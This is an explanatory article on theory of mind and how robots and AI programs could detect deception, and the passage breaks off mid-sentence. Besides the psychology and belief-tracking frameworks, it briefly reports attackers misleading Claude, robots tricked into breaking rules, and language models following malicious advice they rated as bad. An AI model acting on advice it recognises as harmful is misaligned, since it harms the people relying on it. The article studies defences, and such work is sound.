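# Theory of mind in robots that detect and respond to deception: first-order and second-order belief tracking

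## What is theory of mind, and how are its orders counted?

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to oneself and others, and to use them to predict or explain behaviour. Two psychologists ran the first experiment on it in 1978, with a chimpanzee, and within a few years researchers were testing children. It matters to robotics because a machine that works among people has to guess what they know and want, and some of them will lie to it.

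*Recognizing Deception* (Bridewell and Isaac, 2011) describes a patient who tells an emergency physician that he has a terrible headache. She asks whether he has tried Tylenol. He says he is allergic to Tylenol but that Vicodin helped last time. Vicodin combines a narcotic, hydrocodone, with acetaminophen, and Tylenol is a trade name for acetaminophen, so he is claiming an allergy to an ingredient of the drug that he says helped him. The paper uses this scene to work out what a program in the physician's place would have to represent to notice what is going on.

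If a man says that Vicodin works for him and that he is allergic to it, a program that records every statement as a fact can detect the contradiction, then drop one of the claims or suggest ibuprofen. But he may have confused two drug names, or he may be trying to get the narcotic. To tell these cases apart, the program must represent what he believes about his allergy, what he wants, and what he wants the program to believe.

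Will Bridewell of Stanford and Alistair Isaac of the University of Michigan argued in 2011 that a machine that copes with deception must represent the beliefs, goals and intentions of the agents it deals with, as well as its own. They judged that most, if not all, existing frameworks for intelligent systems treated all the information they received as true.

A belief is content that can be true or false. A goal is a state of the world that an agent would like to bring about, and an intention is an action the agent may take in pursuit of a goal. A false belief is one that the believer sincerely holds but that the agent attributing it considers untrue. Ignorance is the lack of a belief either way, as when a patient believes neither that he has an allergy nor that he lacks it.

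### Premack and Woodruff's chimpanzee

Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether the chimpanzee has a "theory of mind", that is, whether it attributes mental states at all. They chose the word "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because whoever infers them can use them to predict what others will do. They left the question of whether the animal's theory was a good one for later.

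The subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee who had spent most of her life in the laboratory. She watched thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage much like hers, trying to reach bananas. The bananas hung from the ceiling, lay outside the bars, or lay beyond a box that blocked his reach. In a fourth problem, the box was weighed down with cement blocks. The trainer froze the last five seconds of the tape, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed the man doing what would solve his problem, and left the room to avoid giving the answer away. Sarah put her choice beside the television and rang a bell. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the cement-block problem. In a later series, the actor faced a locked cage, a dead heater, an unplugged phonograph and a loose hose, and the photographs showed, for instance, a key that was intact, twisted or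 broken. Sarah made one mistake in twelve trials.

Premack and Woodruff proposed that Sarah took the man to want the bananas and to know how to get them. They could rule out that she merely matched objects in the photograph to objects on the tape, since every object appeared in every scene of the banana problems. They had more difficulty ruling out that she was completing a familiar sequence, or that she imagined herself in the cage and picked what she would do. A further test provided evidence against this last explanation. The man on the banana tapes was Sarah's favourite trainer, so they filmed the same problems again with a man she showed no affection for, and added photographs of mishaps for both. She chose the good outcome eight times out of eight for the favourite and two times out of eight for the other man. Her choices therefore depended on who the actor was, but this is evidence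 about her preferences and only weak evidence about whether she attributed beliefs. When they tried to test whether she attributed knowledge, with a four-year-old girl and a woman as actors, Sarah chose the correct solution five times out of six for each, a result Premack and Woodruff called indeterminate.

A more fundamental problem is that Sarah could have responded correctly to the banana tapes without distinguishing the man's beliefs from her own. Bloom and German (2000), who trace this point to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others, illustrate it with a basket of chocolate. If A knows that the chocolate is in the basket and sees B looking for food, A can expect B to try the basket simply because the chocolate is there, without considering what B believes. Predictions based on B's belief differ from predictions based on the chocolate's actual location only when B is wrong about where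 it is, which is why false belief became the standard test.

The evidence for chimpanzees on that test is mixed. Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed thirty years of research and found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand others' goals, intentions, perceptions and knowledge, but none that they understand false beliefs. Discover Wildlife has since reported an experiment led by Fumihiro Kano in which apes expected an actor to search where he had last seen an object, even though the apes knew it was no longer there.

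### The hidden chocolate

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the test for children in 1983 in *Beliefs about beliefs*, whose subtitle ends with "young children's understanding of deception". In the version in Butterfill's lecture notes, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue box and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green box. Maxi comes back wanting his chocolate, and the child being tested is asked where Maxi will look.

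The correct answer is the blue box, even though the chocolate is no longer there. A child who points to the green box has answered from what she herself knows. The paper's abstract, reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, gives the results for children who saw two such sketches. None of the three- to four-year-olds got both right, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Poor memory explains little of this, since the four- to six-year-olds who answered incorrectly had forgotten the original hiding place in only about 20% of cases.

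In the next part of the sketches, the protagonist wants either to tell a friend where the object is or to deceive a rival about it. Maxi, for example, still thinks the chocolate is in the blue box, so he will honestly but wrongly send his friend there, and he will try to lie to his rival by naming the green one, where the chocolate actually is. A child can answer correctly only by working from Maxi's belief, and the children who had passed the search question did so 85% of the time, whatever their age. Another group heard a story in which two characters' goals conflict and one of them makes a convenient statement. Four- to five-year-olds correctly judged the statement to be a lie only 28% of the time, while five- to six-year-olds did so 94% of the time.

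Much of the work on machines uses a variant from Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), with two characters called Sally and Anne. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, Anne moves it to her own box, and Sally returns. The experimenter asks where Sally will look, where the marble really is, and where it was in the beginning. A child who fails the last two questions, which are controls, has not followed the story, so a correct answer about Sally may be luck.

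Researchers still dispute what four-year-olds show by passing the false-belief task. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) describe sceptics who think that children of this age, and even older ones, may rely on much simpler heuristics. These sceptics point to puzzling results from control stories in which the protagonist's belief is true. A correct answer to "where will she look?" therefore does not by itself prove that whoever gave it tracks anyone's beliefs. Yet infants of fifteen months already seem to have some implicit grasp of other minds. van Ditmarsch, Hendriks and Verbrugge (2020), in *Editors’ Review and Introduction*, mention one proposal for reconciling this with children's later failures on the task, which is that an early system is fast but inflexible and a later one is flexible but slow.

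### The ice-cream van

Two years after the chocolate test, Perner and Wimmer introduced a second-order version. In Nematzadeh and colleagues' retelling, John and Mary are together in the park when they see an ice-cream van. The ice-cream man tells them he will stay there until later in the afternoon, and Mary goes home. He then changes his mind and tells John he is going to the church. On the way he meets Mary and tells her too, but John does not know this. The test question is where John thinks Mary will go to get ice cream.

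John thinks Mary will go to the park. By this point both children know where the van is, and the only false belief left is John's belief about what Mary believes. A control question checks that the child being tested understands that Mary knows the van is at the church.

Perner and Wimmer found that children of six and seven could answer second-order belief questions, but the age depends on how the story is told. *Desires and beliefs* (Bianco, Cornaggia and colleagues, 2025) compares the original story, which children begin to pass at about seven, with a simplified one that they begin to pass at about five. The two differ in length, number of characters and scenes, and feedback on the probe questions, so the original partly measures memory and language. In the literature that Bianco and colleagues review, about 65% of children pass second-order tasks at seven, and all typically developing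 children do by eleven. Bianco and colleagues also gave a new set of stories to 59 Italian children between five and eight, and every age group scored below chance wherever a false belief was involved.

Children's errors are also informative, but in an ordinary second-order story the wrong answer is ambiguous, because "the church" is both where the van is and where Mary believes it is. In *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017) added a third location so that these two answers would differ. Murat leaves his chocolate in a drawer. His sister Ayla moves it to the toy box, not noticing that Murat is watching through the window. Later, when both are out, their mother moves it to the TV stand. Children are then asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look for the chocolate.

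The right answer is the drawer. A child who names the TV stand is reporting the actual location, and a child who names the toy box is reporting what Murat believes. Arslan and colleagues put such questions to 72 children aged five and six. Only 17% of the answers were right. Of the wrong ones, 65% reported a first-order belief, like the toy box, and 29% reported the actual location, like the TV stand. So most of the children who failed were already tracking somebody's belief, but at the first order instead of the second.

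### Counting the levels

Hayashi warns in a review of the field that researchers do not all count the orders of theory of mind in the same way. Perner and Wimmer count only the mental states that someone attributes to others, which is the most convenient convention for machines.

The order of a robot's belief is the number of nested mental states it attributes to others, so the robot's own believing is not counted. Suppose a robot believes P, the statement "the van is at the park". It has attributed no mental state to anyone, so the order is zero. If it believes "Pratt believes P", it has attributed one state, which makes the belief first-order, the kind needed to pass the chocolate test. "Pratt believes that Jones believes P" contains two attributed states and is second-order. Replacing Pratt with John and Jones with Mary gives the answer to the ice-cream question. Bianco and colleagues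 count the same way when they describe first-order reasoning as "I think that you think", where only the second "think" is counted.

A robot that records what Pratt believes about the world is doing first-order belief tracking. If it also records what Pratt believes about Jones's beliefs, it is doing second-order belief tracking. Second-order attribution is a broader category, because the two mental states need not both be beliefs. For example, "Pratt wants Jones to believe P" is second-order because it attributes to Pratt a goal about Jones's belief. The robot itself can be Jones, as when Pratt wants it to believe P.

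Isaac and Bridewell's numbering runs one higher than Perner and Wimmer's, which can easily confuse readers who go from their papers to the psychology. In another of their cases, a mother invents illnesses for a healthy daughter. The doctor believes that the girl is well, and he might also believe that the mother believes her to be ill. Bridewell and Isaac argue that to represent deception he needs "a third layer", in which he believes that the mother wants him to believe that the girl is ill. They reach three because they count the doctor's own belief. What they elsewhere call a "tertiary" structure is a second-order attribution by Perner and Wimmer's count.

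| What the robot holds | Order (Perner and Wimmer) | Layers, with the robot's own belief included |
|---|---|---|
| P | zero | one |
| Pratt believes P | first | two |
| Pratt believes that Jones believes P | second | three |
| Pratt wants the robot to believe P | second | three |

Beliefs about beliefs can be nested more deeply than this, but Premack and Woodruff guessed that about four levels are enough to make people uncomfortable.

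### A working definition of deception

To deceive is to intentionally cause or sustain a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. Sustaining a belief includes deliberately prolonging a mistaken belief that someone already holds. Deception does not require speech, and van Ditmarsch and colleagues give the example of acting as if you had not seen your friend walk out of the bar. A person can deceive by lying, but also with a true statement or with silence, which van Ditmarsch and colleagues count as deception when the situation calls for an answer.

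A deceiver must think the belief he induces is false, but it can turn out to be true. Maxi deceives his rival by sending him to the green box, because he thinks the chocolate is elsewhere, even though the rival finds it there. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner likewise invents a hiding place for his comrade and accidentally gives away the real one. The definition of lying that Bridewell and Isaac borrow requires the statement to be false, so it would cover neither case. The looser condition is more useful for a machine, which should still be wary of a speaker who tried to mislead and failed by luck.

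By definition, thinking of someone as a deceiver means attributing to him a goal about another person's belief, which is a second-order attribution. The machine in the emergency department therefore needs second-order attribution to think "this man is trying to deceive me." Whether it could identify him as a liar without that thought is a separate, empirical question.

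## Why must a machine keep its own beliefs apart from other people's?

A machine with a single list of beliefs has no good place to record a lie. Suppose a patient falsely claims to have an allergy. If the machine adds the allergy to its list, it believes he has it. If it leaves the allergy out, it loses the fact that he claimed to have one, which may be important evidence about him. Bridewell and Isaac propose giving the machine one store of beliefs for itself and another for each person it deals with, and letting it move entries between them when it changes its mind about somebody.

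They illustrate this with three versions of the emergency physician. All three want to treat the patient, know what Tylenol and Vicodin contain, and hear the same claims from him.

### Three physicians

The naive physician works like the program that records every statement as a fact. She intends to give the patient Vicodin, then infers that he must be allergic to it too. She stores no information about his mind, so she can change the prescription but cannot consider that he made up the allergy.

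The sceptical physician accepts nothing the patient says, perhaps because a nurse has warned her that he is an addict who often comes in for narcotics. When he complains of a headache, she records only that he wants her to believe he has one. Bridewell and Isaac write this as (B Patient (G (B Physician (has-headache Patient)))), where B stands for an agent's beliefs and G for its goals. She puts all his claims into a nested model of herself as the patient would like her to be. This imagined physician also wants to treat him, so the real one can infer that she would give him Vicodin. The real physician thus learns what his claims would lead her to do, without forming the intention herself. But she still has to decide which of his claims to accept, and she would treat an honest patient with the same suspicion.

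The adaptive physician starts out naive and runs into the same contradiction. She could drop one of the conflicting beliefs, change her plan, or treat the conversation as deceptive. She chooses the last because the patient may have an ulterior motive. Vicodin would relieve his pain but, unlike Tylenol, would also intoxicate him. Bridewell and Isaac consider a possible motive only when there is a contradiction to explain, since a machine that inferred deception from motive alone would seem paranoid. If the drugs were Advil and Motrin, which share an ingredient but contain no narcotic, she could conclude that he was confused.

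Once the doctor decides that the patient may be lying, she moves everything that depends on his word out of her own beliefs and into the nested model. She keeps her goal of treating him because it comes from her role. She can then infer that he wants to be intoxicated and recommend a rehabilitation clinic as treatment.

In this table, "own" means the physician's own store and "nested" means the model of her as the patient wants her to be.

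| Moment | Naive | Sceptical | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| He reports a headache | Own: headache | Own: none of his claims. Nested: headache | Own: headache |
| He claims an allergy to Tylenol | Own: headache, Tylenol allergy | Own: none of his claims. Nested: headache, Tylenol allergy | Own: headache, Tylenol allergy |
| He says Vicodin helped | Own: both of these, Vicodin effective, Vicodin allergy (inferred); intention to give Vicodin | Own: none of his claims. Nested: headache, Tylenol allergy, Vicodin effective; intention to give Vicodin | Own: the same as the naive physician |
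| She responds to the contradiction | Own: one claim or the intention removed | Own: whichever claims she decides to accept | Own: patient is seeking drugs; intention to recommend rehabilitation. Nested: headache, Tylenol allergy, Vicodin effective; intention to give Vicodin |

The adaptive physician also stops believing the headache is real, although nothing in the conversation contradicts it and drug seekers get headaches too. She would do better to judge each claim separately. Bridewell and Isaac worked through the example by hand in 2011 and left the implementation for later, so it shows what their stores can represent but not how often such a machine would be right.

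### How the stores work

Each agent model stores beliefs, goals and intentions in separate partitions. An entry's meaning depends on where it is stored. For example, "the patient is intoxicated" is an observation in the physician's belief store and a motive in the patient's goal store. Each entry also has tags, including one for its source and one for how firmly the machine holds it. The adaptive physician needs the source tags to identify which beliefs came from the patient and should be moved.

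Copying everything the machine knows into every agent model would be wasteful. Bridewell and Isaac avoid this with default ascription, a rule from ViewGen, Afzal Ballim and Yorick Wilks's program for modeling what the participants in a conversation believe. Under this rule, the machine assumes that other people share its beliefs unless there is evidence that they do not. Wilks and Bien (1983) gave an early version in *Beliefs, Points of View, and Multiple Environments*, using the example of a man called Frank who believes he is a robot. The system believes that Frank has two hands and assumes that he believes it too, though he has never said so. It has to store only his unusual belief that he is a robot.

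ViewGen builds models of other people's beliefs only when it needs them. Ballim, Wilks and Barnden (1991), in *Belief Ascription, Metaphor, and Intensional Identification*, defend this choice by asking whether you already know what Mr. Gorbachev believes the U.S. President believes about Colonel Qaddafi. You can work out an answer, but you probably hadn't already stored one.

By default, the system copies its own beliefs into its model of another person, except where they conflict with a belief that person explicitly holds. In an example from Ballim and colleagues, a system acting as a medical diagnostician believes that John is six feet tall and unhealthy, while John believes he is healthy. The system copies the height into its model of John's view of himself, but not "unhealthy", because that conflicts with what John already believes. The conflicting belief need not be a literal negation.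 If the system knows that nobody can be both sick and healthy, John's belief that he is healthy will also stop it from copying "sick".

Once the machine has built a model of another agent, it can reason from the beliefs in that model. Bridewell and Isaac store one set of inference rules and apply it to every agent, so the sceptical physician uses the same rules to work out what the imagined physician would do.

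Assuming by default that others share one's beliefs gives the wrong answer for some beliefs. Ballim and colleagues list technical expertise, self-knowledge and secrets. I know how many fillings I have, but I would not assume that you know unless you were my dentist. Technical expertise matters in the emergency room, where the physician knows that Vicodin contains the same ingredient as Tylenol. If she assumes that the patient knows this too, she will conclude that he realises his claims conflict, and an honest mistake will look like a lie. If she treats it as medical expertise, she can allow that he may not know. Bridewell and Isaac's framework makes the harsher reading easy to reach by accident, because all agents share the same inference rules. If a programmer encodes the fact about the ingredient as a rule, the system will treat every patient as knowing it.

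Goals raise a similar problem. In *An ascription-based approach to Speech Acts*, Lee and Wilks extended ViewGen to goals and intentions but did not let it ascribe them by default, because people drop a goal once they have achieved it and what they want often depends on their role. Lee and Wilks instead used stereotypes, such as the assumption that doctors want to cure patients, and inferred other goals from what people did. Bridewell and Isaac, by contrast, do let an agent inherit goals.

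### The mother and the x-ray

In Bridewell and Isaac's other medical dialogue, the mother who invents illnesses for her healthy daughter tells the doctor that the girl has chronic sinus problems, headaches and constant drainage. The girl has already seen three doctors and had sinus surgery twice. The doctor examines her and says she appears fine. The mother repeats that the girl always has headaches and drainage, and asks for an x-ray "to see for certain".

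The examination contradicts the mother's account, so the doctor keeps what he observed and moves her claims into a nested model. He himself now believes that the girl is healthy and has a history of repeated examinations and surgery. In the nested model, the doctor believes that she has sinusitis and intends to order the x-ray. But there is no narcotic to explain the mother's behaviour, and Bridewell and Isaac's diagram has question marks in place of her goals. They suggest that she has a psychological need that the doctor cannot identify, and that it may be enough for him to know that she has an ulterior motive.

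This changes the order in which the doctor reasons. With the drug seeker, suspecting a lie helped him reach a diagnosis. Here he starts from the girl's good health and her mother's insistence on an x-ray, and infers that the mother's goal is to get an unnecessary test. From this he infers Münchausen by proxy, a condition in which a carer invents or causes someone's illness, and only then concludes that the mother has been lying.

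The inference is weak because it uses the doctor's judgment that the x-ray is unnecessary to describe what the mother is trying to do. A worried mother who sincerely thinks the doctors have missed something would also insist on the x-ray, but she would not be trying to get an unnecessary test, because she thinks it is needed. The doctor can distinguish her from the mother in the example only by finding out what she believes about her daughter's health.

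The default rule could easily settle this question without evidence. The mother's belief store is empty in the diagram, so the rule assigns her the doctor's belief that the girl is healthy, which makes her a liar. If the examination result counts as medical expertise, the rule does not assign her that belief, and she may be sincere. The rule also assigns her the doctor's goal that the girl be healthy, even though her behaviour puts that goal in doubt, so Lee and Wilks's caution about goals seems right here.

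Wrongly suspecting a lie and missing a real one can both do harm. Bridewell and Isaac point out that doctors can overlook strong evidence of deception because a false accusation has serious consequences and because they know parents rarely invent illnesses. A language model in the doctor's place might overlook it for another reason. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found that models trained to behave well attributed more benevolent and less malevolent motives to a whistleblower than people did. The signal for malevolent motives was also weak in the models' internal states, so the models were not just toning down their answers. A whistleblower differs from a lying parent, but the result is a reason to doubt that such a model would fill in the mother's missing motive correctly.

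### A robot among soda cans

A robot that believes a lie may act on it. Gordon Briggs of Tufts University made this argument in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012), using a deliberately trivial moral rule. The robot must not knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. In the paper, an operator tries to trick a series of imaginary robots into knocking down somebody else's red tower.

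The robot GI-1, short for "gullible idiot", believes everything it hears. When its operator orders it to drive into a red tower, it refuses. The operator then says that its sensor is malfunctioning and the tower is really green, and GI-1 drives into it. Its successor, GI-2, can check its sensors and trusts them over what people say. But when the operator says that the former owner has given him the red tower, GI-2 drives into it too.

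The next design, GI/PS-1, adds a "paranoid skeptic", which cooperates until someone gives it an unethical order and then believes nothing that person says. This defeats the dishonest operator, but it also makes the robot useless to a user who forgot which tower was which, because the robot won't believe their explanation.

Briggs concludes that the robot has to distinguish intended from unintended wrongdoing. It would need to know whether the operator understands the rule, realises that his command will destroy the tower, and still wants it carried out. Briggs suggests that the robot ask, for example by objecting that going straight would knock down the red tower. An honest user can then apologise, but a dishonest one can lie again, and Briggs admits that it is hard to judge whether someone is trustworthy from more of his own statements. He thinks Bridewell and Isaac's approach could readily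 be adapted to the problem.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who misled the company's AI model, Claude, about who they were.

Some of the failures in Briggs's story have simpler remedies than theory of mind. GI-2 could have asked for proof that the tower had changed hands without forming any opinion about the operator's beliefs or goals. This raises the question of how many such failures a machine could avoid just by keeping track of its sources.

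### Would source tags be enough?

A machine could tag every statement with its source and give each source a reliability score. When a statement turned out to be false, the machine would lower the source's score and stop relying on its other statements. Bridewell and Isaac objected in 2011 that existing methods for revising beliefs could trust some sources more than others but did not infer that trust from the conversation itself. A program can overcome this limitation by updating reliability scores during the conversation. In Lee and Wilks's model of minds, an agent may adopt someone else's belief only if it holds no contrary belief and considers that person trustworthy.

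An emergency physician who used only tags and scores would lower the patient's score and set aside his claims when she noticed the contradiction. She would no longer intend to give him Vicodin but would still want to treat him, and she would be careful with whatever he said next. She would therefore have much of the protection that the adaptive physician gets from her nested model.

Recent evidence suggests that scores can help language models too. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models tasks with another model as adviser. The tasks were to find a safe download among websites carrying viruses, choose the best deal among listings that included a scam, or pick the code change that fixed a security flaw. The adviser had the right answer and hidden instructions either to help or to mislead. Without advice, the models' average success rates ranged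 from 67.2% to 74.4%. Malicious advice lowered performance by an average of 40.6 percentage points, and benevolent advice raised it by 19.9.

When Robinson and colleagues asked the models to estimate the value of following the advice, the models reliably rated helpful suggestions above harmful ones. They had been following bad advice they could recognise as bad. The researchers therefore built a "vigilance harness", a program around the model that uses its estimates to update a score for the adviser and compares that score with the model's own competence at the task. The harness helped the models regain the performance they had without advice when the advice was malicious, and keep most of the benefit when it was good. It scores how useful the advice is and doesn't need a record of what the adviser believes.

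The conditions suited a score because the adviser's aim did not change during a task and the models could inspect the links, listings or code. There were also only 24 tasks. By contrast, a physician cannot inspect a patient's headache and may meet the patient only once.

Even an accurate score would not help her predict what he will do next. Suppose she offers him ibuprofen. He will probably accept it if he has confused two drug names, but if he wants a narcotic, he will probably find a problem with ibuprofen too. A physician who has recorded his goal can expect this objection, while one who has only a low score for him knows only that his next statement may be unreliable. ViewGen could make such predictions by running its own planner on the beliefs and goals it attributed to someone else.

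Scores also do not distinguish mistakes from deception. The patient who confuses Advil with Motrin contradicts himself in the same way as the one who wants Vicodin, so both lose the same number of points. The problem is extreme in GI/PS-1, which trusts a user either completely or not at all. Mark Lee's *Eliminating deceptions and mistaken belief to infer conversational implicature* gives a minimal example in which David tells the system that Mark isn't here, but the system believes that Mark is. If the system also believes that David knows Mark is here, it can infer that David is trying to deceive it. If it believes that David thinks Mark is away, it can infer that he is mistaken. If it has no information about what David believes, it cannot tell whether he is being deceptive or is mistaken.

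A finer score, based on patterns in hospital records, could separate the two cases without representing anyone's desires. The records might show that patients who report a Tylenol allergy and then ask for Vicodin are often seeking narcotics, while those who confuse Advil with Motrin are not. Such a score would work less well against Briggs's operator, who lies about the sensor and then about who owns the tower. These lies have little in common except what he wants the robot to do, so a robot that has recorded his goal is better prepared for a third lie.

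Many situations do not require this much preparation. Bridewell and Isaac, in *Reasoning About Deceit*, accept that someone watching the news may care only whether the statements are true, but argue that a listener who has to respond to a speaker needs to know more. Wilks and Bien similarly thought that a student in a mathematics lecture does not normally ask why the lecturer is telling him something, so he has no need to model the lecturer. In the *Belief Neglect* experiments, participants ignored other agents' beliefs when they could predict behaviour without them, and this appeared to be their default. A machine could likewise rely on source tags in routine conversation and build a nested model when a contradiction makes the speaker's beliefs and goals matter. It could then use the tags to identify which statements to move into that model.

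## What separates a lie from a mistake, bullshit, paltering and pandering?

A machine that has noticed a contradiction and built a nested model of the speaker still has to work out what kind of statement it has heard. A used-car salesman might say that the wheels are in great condition. As Bridewell and Isaac point out, if he is lying, the wheels are probably in poor condition. If he doesn't know their condition, the buyer has learned nothing about them. He may also be telling the truth to keep the buyer from thinking about the engine, in which case the wheels are fine and the buyer should ask about the engine. A detector that only labeled the remark "deceptive" would leave the buyer not knowing what to believe or ask next.

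*Mindreading Deception in Dialog* (Isaac and Bridewell, 2014) presents the Framework for Identifying Deceptive Entities (FIDE), a scheme for telling such cases apart. In its example, two employees of a firm called Bartleby & Bartleby are talking at the water cooler. Jones says he hears that Smith is about to become a vice-president. Pratt replies, in cruder words, that this is what you get for sucking up to old man Bartleby. Jones believes that Smith earned the promotion, so he has to decide what to make of Pratt's remark.

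Let P stand for "Smith's promotion was merit-based". Jones believes P and, on the simplest reading, Pratt has just said not(P). FIDE records the whole scene from Jones's side. Jones can judge Pratt only by his own beliefs, so whether Smith really earned the promotion doesn't affect his verdict.

### How FIDE records what Jones thinks

The operators B and G represent an agent's beliefs and goals, as in the emergency room example. (B Jones P) means that Jones believes P, and (B Jones (B Pratt P)) means that Jones believes Pratt believes P. An agent model's belief and goal partitions can each link to another model.

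Jones needs two models to represent Pratt as sincerely mistaken. His model of himself includes the belief P, and it links to a model of Pratt that includes the belief not(P). This is written as (B Jones P) and (B Jones (B Pratt not(P))). The explicit entry not(P) stops Jones from ascribing P to Pratt by default.

If Jones thinks Pratt is lying to him, he needs three models. The first, of his own beliefs, again contains P. The second, of Pratt, has an empty belief partition, so Jones assumes by default that Pratt also believes P. Its goal partition links to the third model, of Jones as Pratt wants him to be, which contains not(P). The notation for this link is (B Jones (G Pratt (B Jones not(P)))), the same form as the sceptical physician's record of her patient's headache.

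Because of the default, a machine that has found a motive can classify Pratt as a liar without evidence about what he believes, as with the mother in the x-ray case.

Pratt may also have no idea why Smith got the job. An empty partition can't represent this, because it means Pratt agrees with Jones. Isaac and Bridewell therefore add an operator, ig(P), for ignorance of P, which blocks default ascription just as not(P) does. An agent with ig(P) among his beliefs knows that he doesn't know. FIDE can't represent somebody who has never thought about the question.

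The rest of the notation deals with motives. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation normally follow certain maxims, one of which is not to say what you believe to be false. FIDE turns this maxim into a goal called T, which is to say something only if you believe it. T is an "ethical goal", meaning that the machine ascribes it to everyone by default and that an ordinary goal can override it. FIDE does not let agents inherit ordinary goals from each other, which makes it closer to Lee and Wilks's cautious treatment of goals than Bridewell and Isaac's 2011 framework was.

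When a goal X outranks T for Pratt, FIDE adds defeat(X, T) to his goals, and X counts as an ulterior motive. X may be the immediate goal of making Jones believe not(P), or a larger goal behind it, such as starting a rivalry between Jones and Smith that would make Pratt's own promotion possible. An ulterior motive is usually secret but doesn't have to be. X can also defeat T without Pratt breaking T. For example, a patient who wants Vicodin to sell may really be in severe pain, and Isaac and Bridewell would still say he has an ulterior motive when he truthfully complains of it.

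They can now define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the speaker believes, made when he has a goal that defeats T. Unlike the definition they borrowed in 2011, this one does not require the statement to be false.

### Nine readings of one remark

Isaac and Bridewell combine three beliefs Pratt might hold with three he might attribute to Jones. They give each of the nine combinations one verdict if Pratt has an ulterior motive and another if he doesn't. In the table, "earned" stands for P, "unsure" for ig(P) and "favouritism" for not(P).

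| Jones believes | Jones thinks Pratt believes | Jones thinks Pratt takes Jones to believe | With an ulterior motive | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| earned | earned | earned | lying | misspoke |
| earned | earned | unsure | lying | misspoke |
| earned | earned | favouritism | lying or pandering | misspoke |
| earned | unsure | earned | bullshit | ignorance |
| earned | unsure | unsure | bullshit | ignorance |
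| earned | unsure | favouritism | bullshit or pandering | ignorance |
| earned | favouritism | earned | paltering | false belief |
| earned | favouritism | unsure | paltering | false belief |
| earned | favouritism | favouritism | paltering or pandering | false belief |

The most charitable explanation is that Pratt holds a false belief. Perhaps he saw Smith and Bartleby talking and misinterpreted what he saw, so he believes not(P), assumes that Jones believes P, and only wants to say what he thinks. Jones can respond by telling him why Smith deserved the job.

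In the second row, Pratt knows that Smith earned the promotion and thinks Jones doesn't know either way. One of the paper's reviewers suggested that liars are typically in this situation. If Pratt has an ulterior motive, he is lying, and Jones will want to know why. If he has none, he misspoke, for instance by saying something about Smith that he meant to say about someone else.

In the fifth row, Pratt doesn't know why Smith got the job and thinks Jones may not know either. Pratt's remark is bullshit if he wants to look well informed about office politics or just enjoys arguing. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt uses this word for speech by someone who neither knows nor cares whether it is true. Jones would gain little by correcting Pratt, who only wants to keep his story going.

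But Pratt may be embarrassed at knowing so little and say something provocative to find out what Jones knows. Isaac and Bridewell classify this as ignorance without an ulterior motive, because he does care about the truth. Under a strict reading of their definition, though, he has one. T requires him to say only what he believes, and he broke it because he wanted information more than he wanted to obey T. Their classification is sensible, but it depends on treating finding out the truth as part of the normal purpose of conversation, which T doesn't cover.

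Pandering appears only where Pratt thinks Jones believes not(P). Suppose Jones seems bitter about Smith's promotion. Pratt may not care how Smith got it, but he blames favouritism so that Jones will think better of him. Isaac and Bridewell also give a deeper analysis, which depends on what Pratt thinks Jones wants him to believe.

The third column of the table matters only for pandering. A machine could identify every other category from what Pratt believes and whether he has an ulterior motive. The categories also overlap. If Pratt knows that Smith earned the job and says otherwise to please Jones, he contradicts his own belief to serve a goal that defeats T, so he is both lying and pandering.

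### When the hearer has no opinion

Jones believes P in every row, so the table covers only cases where the remark contradicts his belief. He could also believe not(P) or be ignorant of P, which would make 27 combinations instead of nine. Many of the lies people tell a robot will be about things it knows nothing about. For example, when the patient in the emergency room says he has a headache, the physician has no belief for him to contradict.

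The definitions would still apply, since they refer only to what the speaker believes and wants, but finding out what he believes is difficult. If the physician records her own ignorance as ig(headache), default ascription will copy it into her model of the patient, and he will appear not to know whether his own head hurts. If she also suspects a motive, she will conclude that he is bullshitting. Ballim and colleagues' exception for self-knowledge would prevent this mistake, but the machine would still need its own grounds for deciding whether he believes what he says.

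People can also try to deceive with a statement that the hearer already believes. James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) includes a joke about two travellers on a train from Moscow. Pavel tells Trofim that he is going to Pinsk. Trofim already knows this, but he calls Pavel a liar because he thinks Pavel said Pinsk to make him believe Minsk. If Trofim is right about the motive, Pavel has tried to deceive him by telling the truth. A machine in Trofim's place would miss this if it looked for deception only after a statement contradicted its beliefs.

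### Misleading with the truth

Paltering is misleading someone by saying things one believes are true, as when a car salesman praises the good wheels to hide a bad engine. The paltering rows of the table don't fit this definition. In them, Pratt sincerely believes that Smith got the job through favouritism, and he says so because of an ulterior motive, perhaps to start a quarrel. He isn't trying to make Jones believe anything about the promotion that he thinks is false.

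In Isaac and Bridewell's prose example of paltering, by contrast, Pratt knows that Smith earned the promotion and that Smith often flatters Bartleby. He mentions the flattery while he and Jones are discussing the promotion, so that Jones will draw the wrong conclusion. Isaac and Bridewell say that reading the remark this way requires separating its literal meaning, that Smith flattered Bartleby, from its implied meaning, that this is why Smith got the job.

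Jones cannot use the table to classify the remark as paltering, because the table has only one proposition for both meanings. Call the literal meaning F. If Jones records the remark as F, it doesn't contradict what he believes, since he can believe that Smith is a flatterer who also deserved promotion, so none of the nine rows applies. If he records it as not(P), the speaker believes P, says not(P) and has an ulterior motive, which the table classifies as lying.

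van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe the structure that the table lacks. A speaker says p, which he believes. He also believes that q is false and that the listener thinks p implies q. With F for p and not(P) for q, this fits Pratt exactly. FIDE's notation can store all of it:

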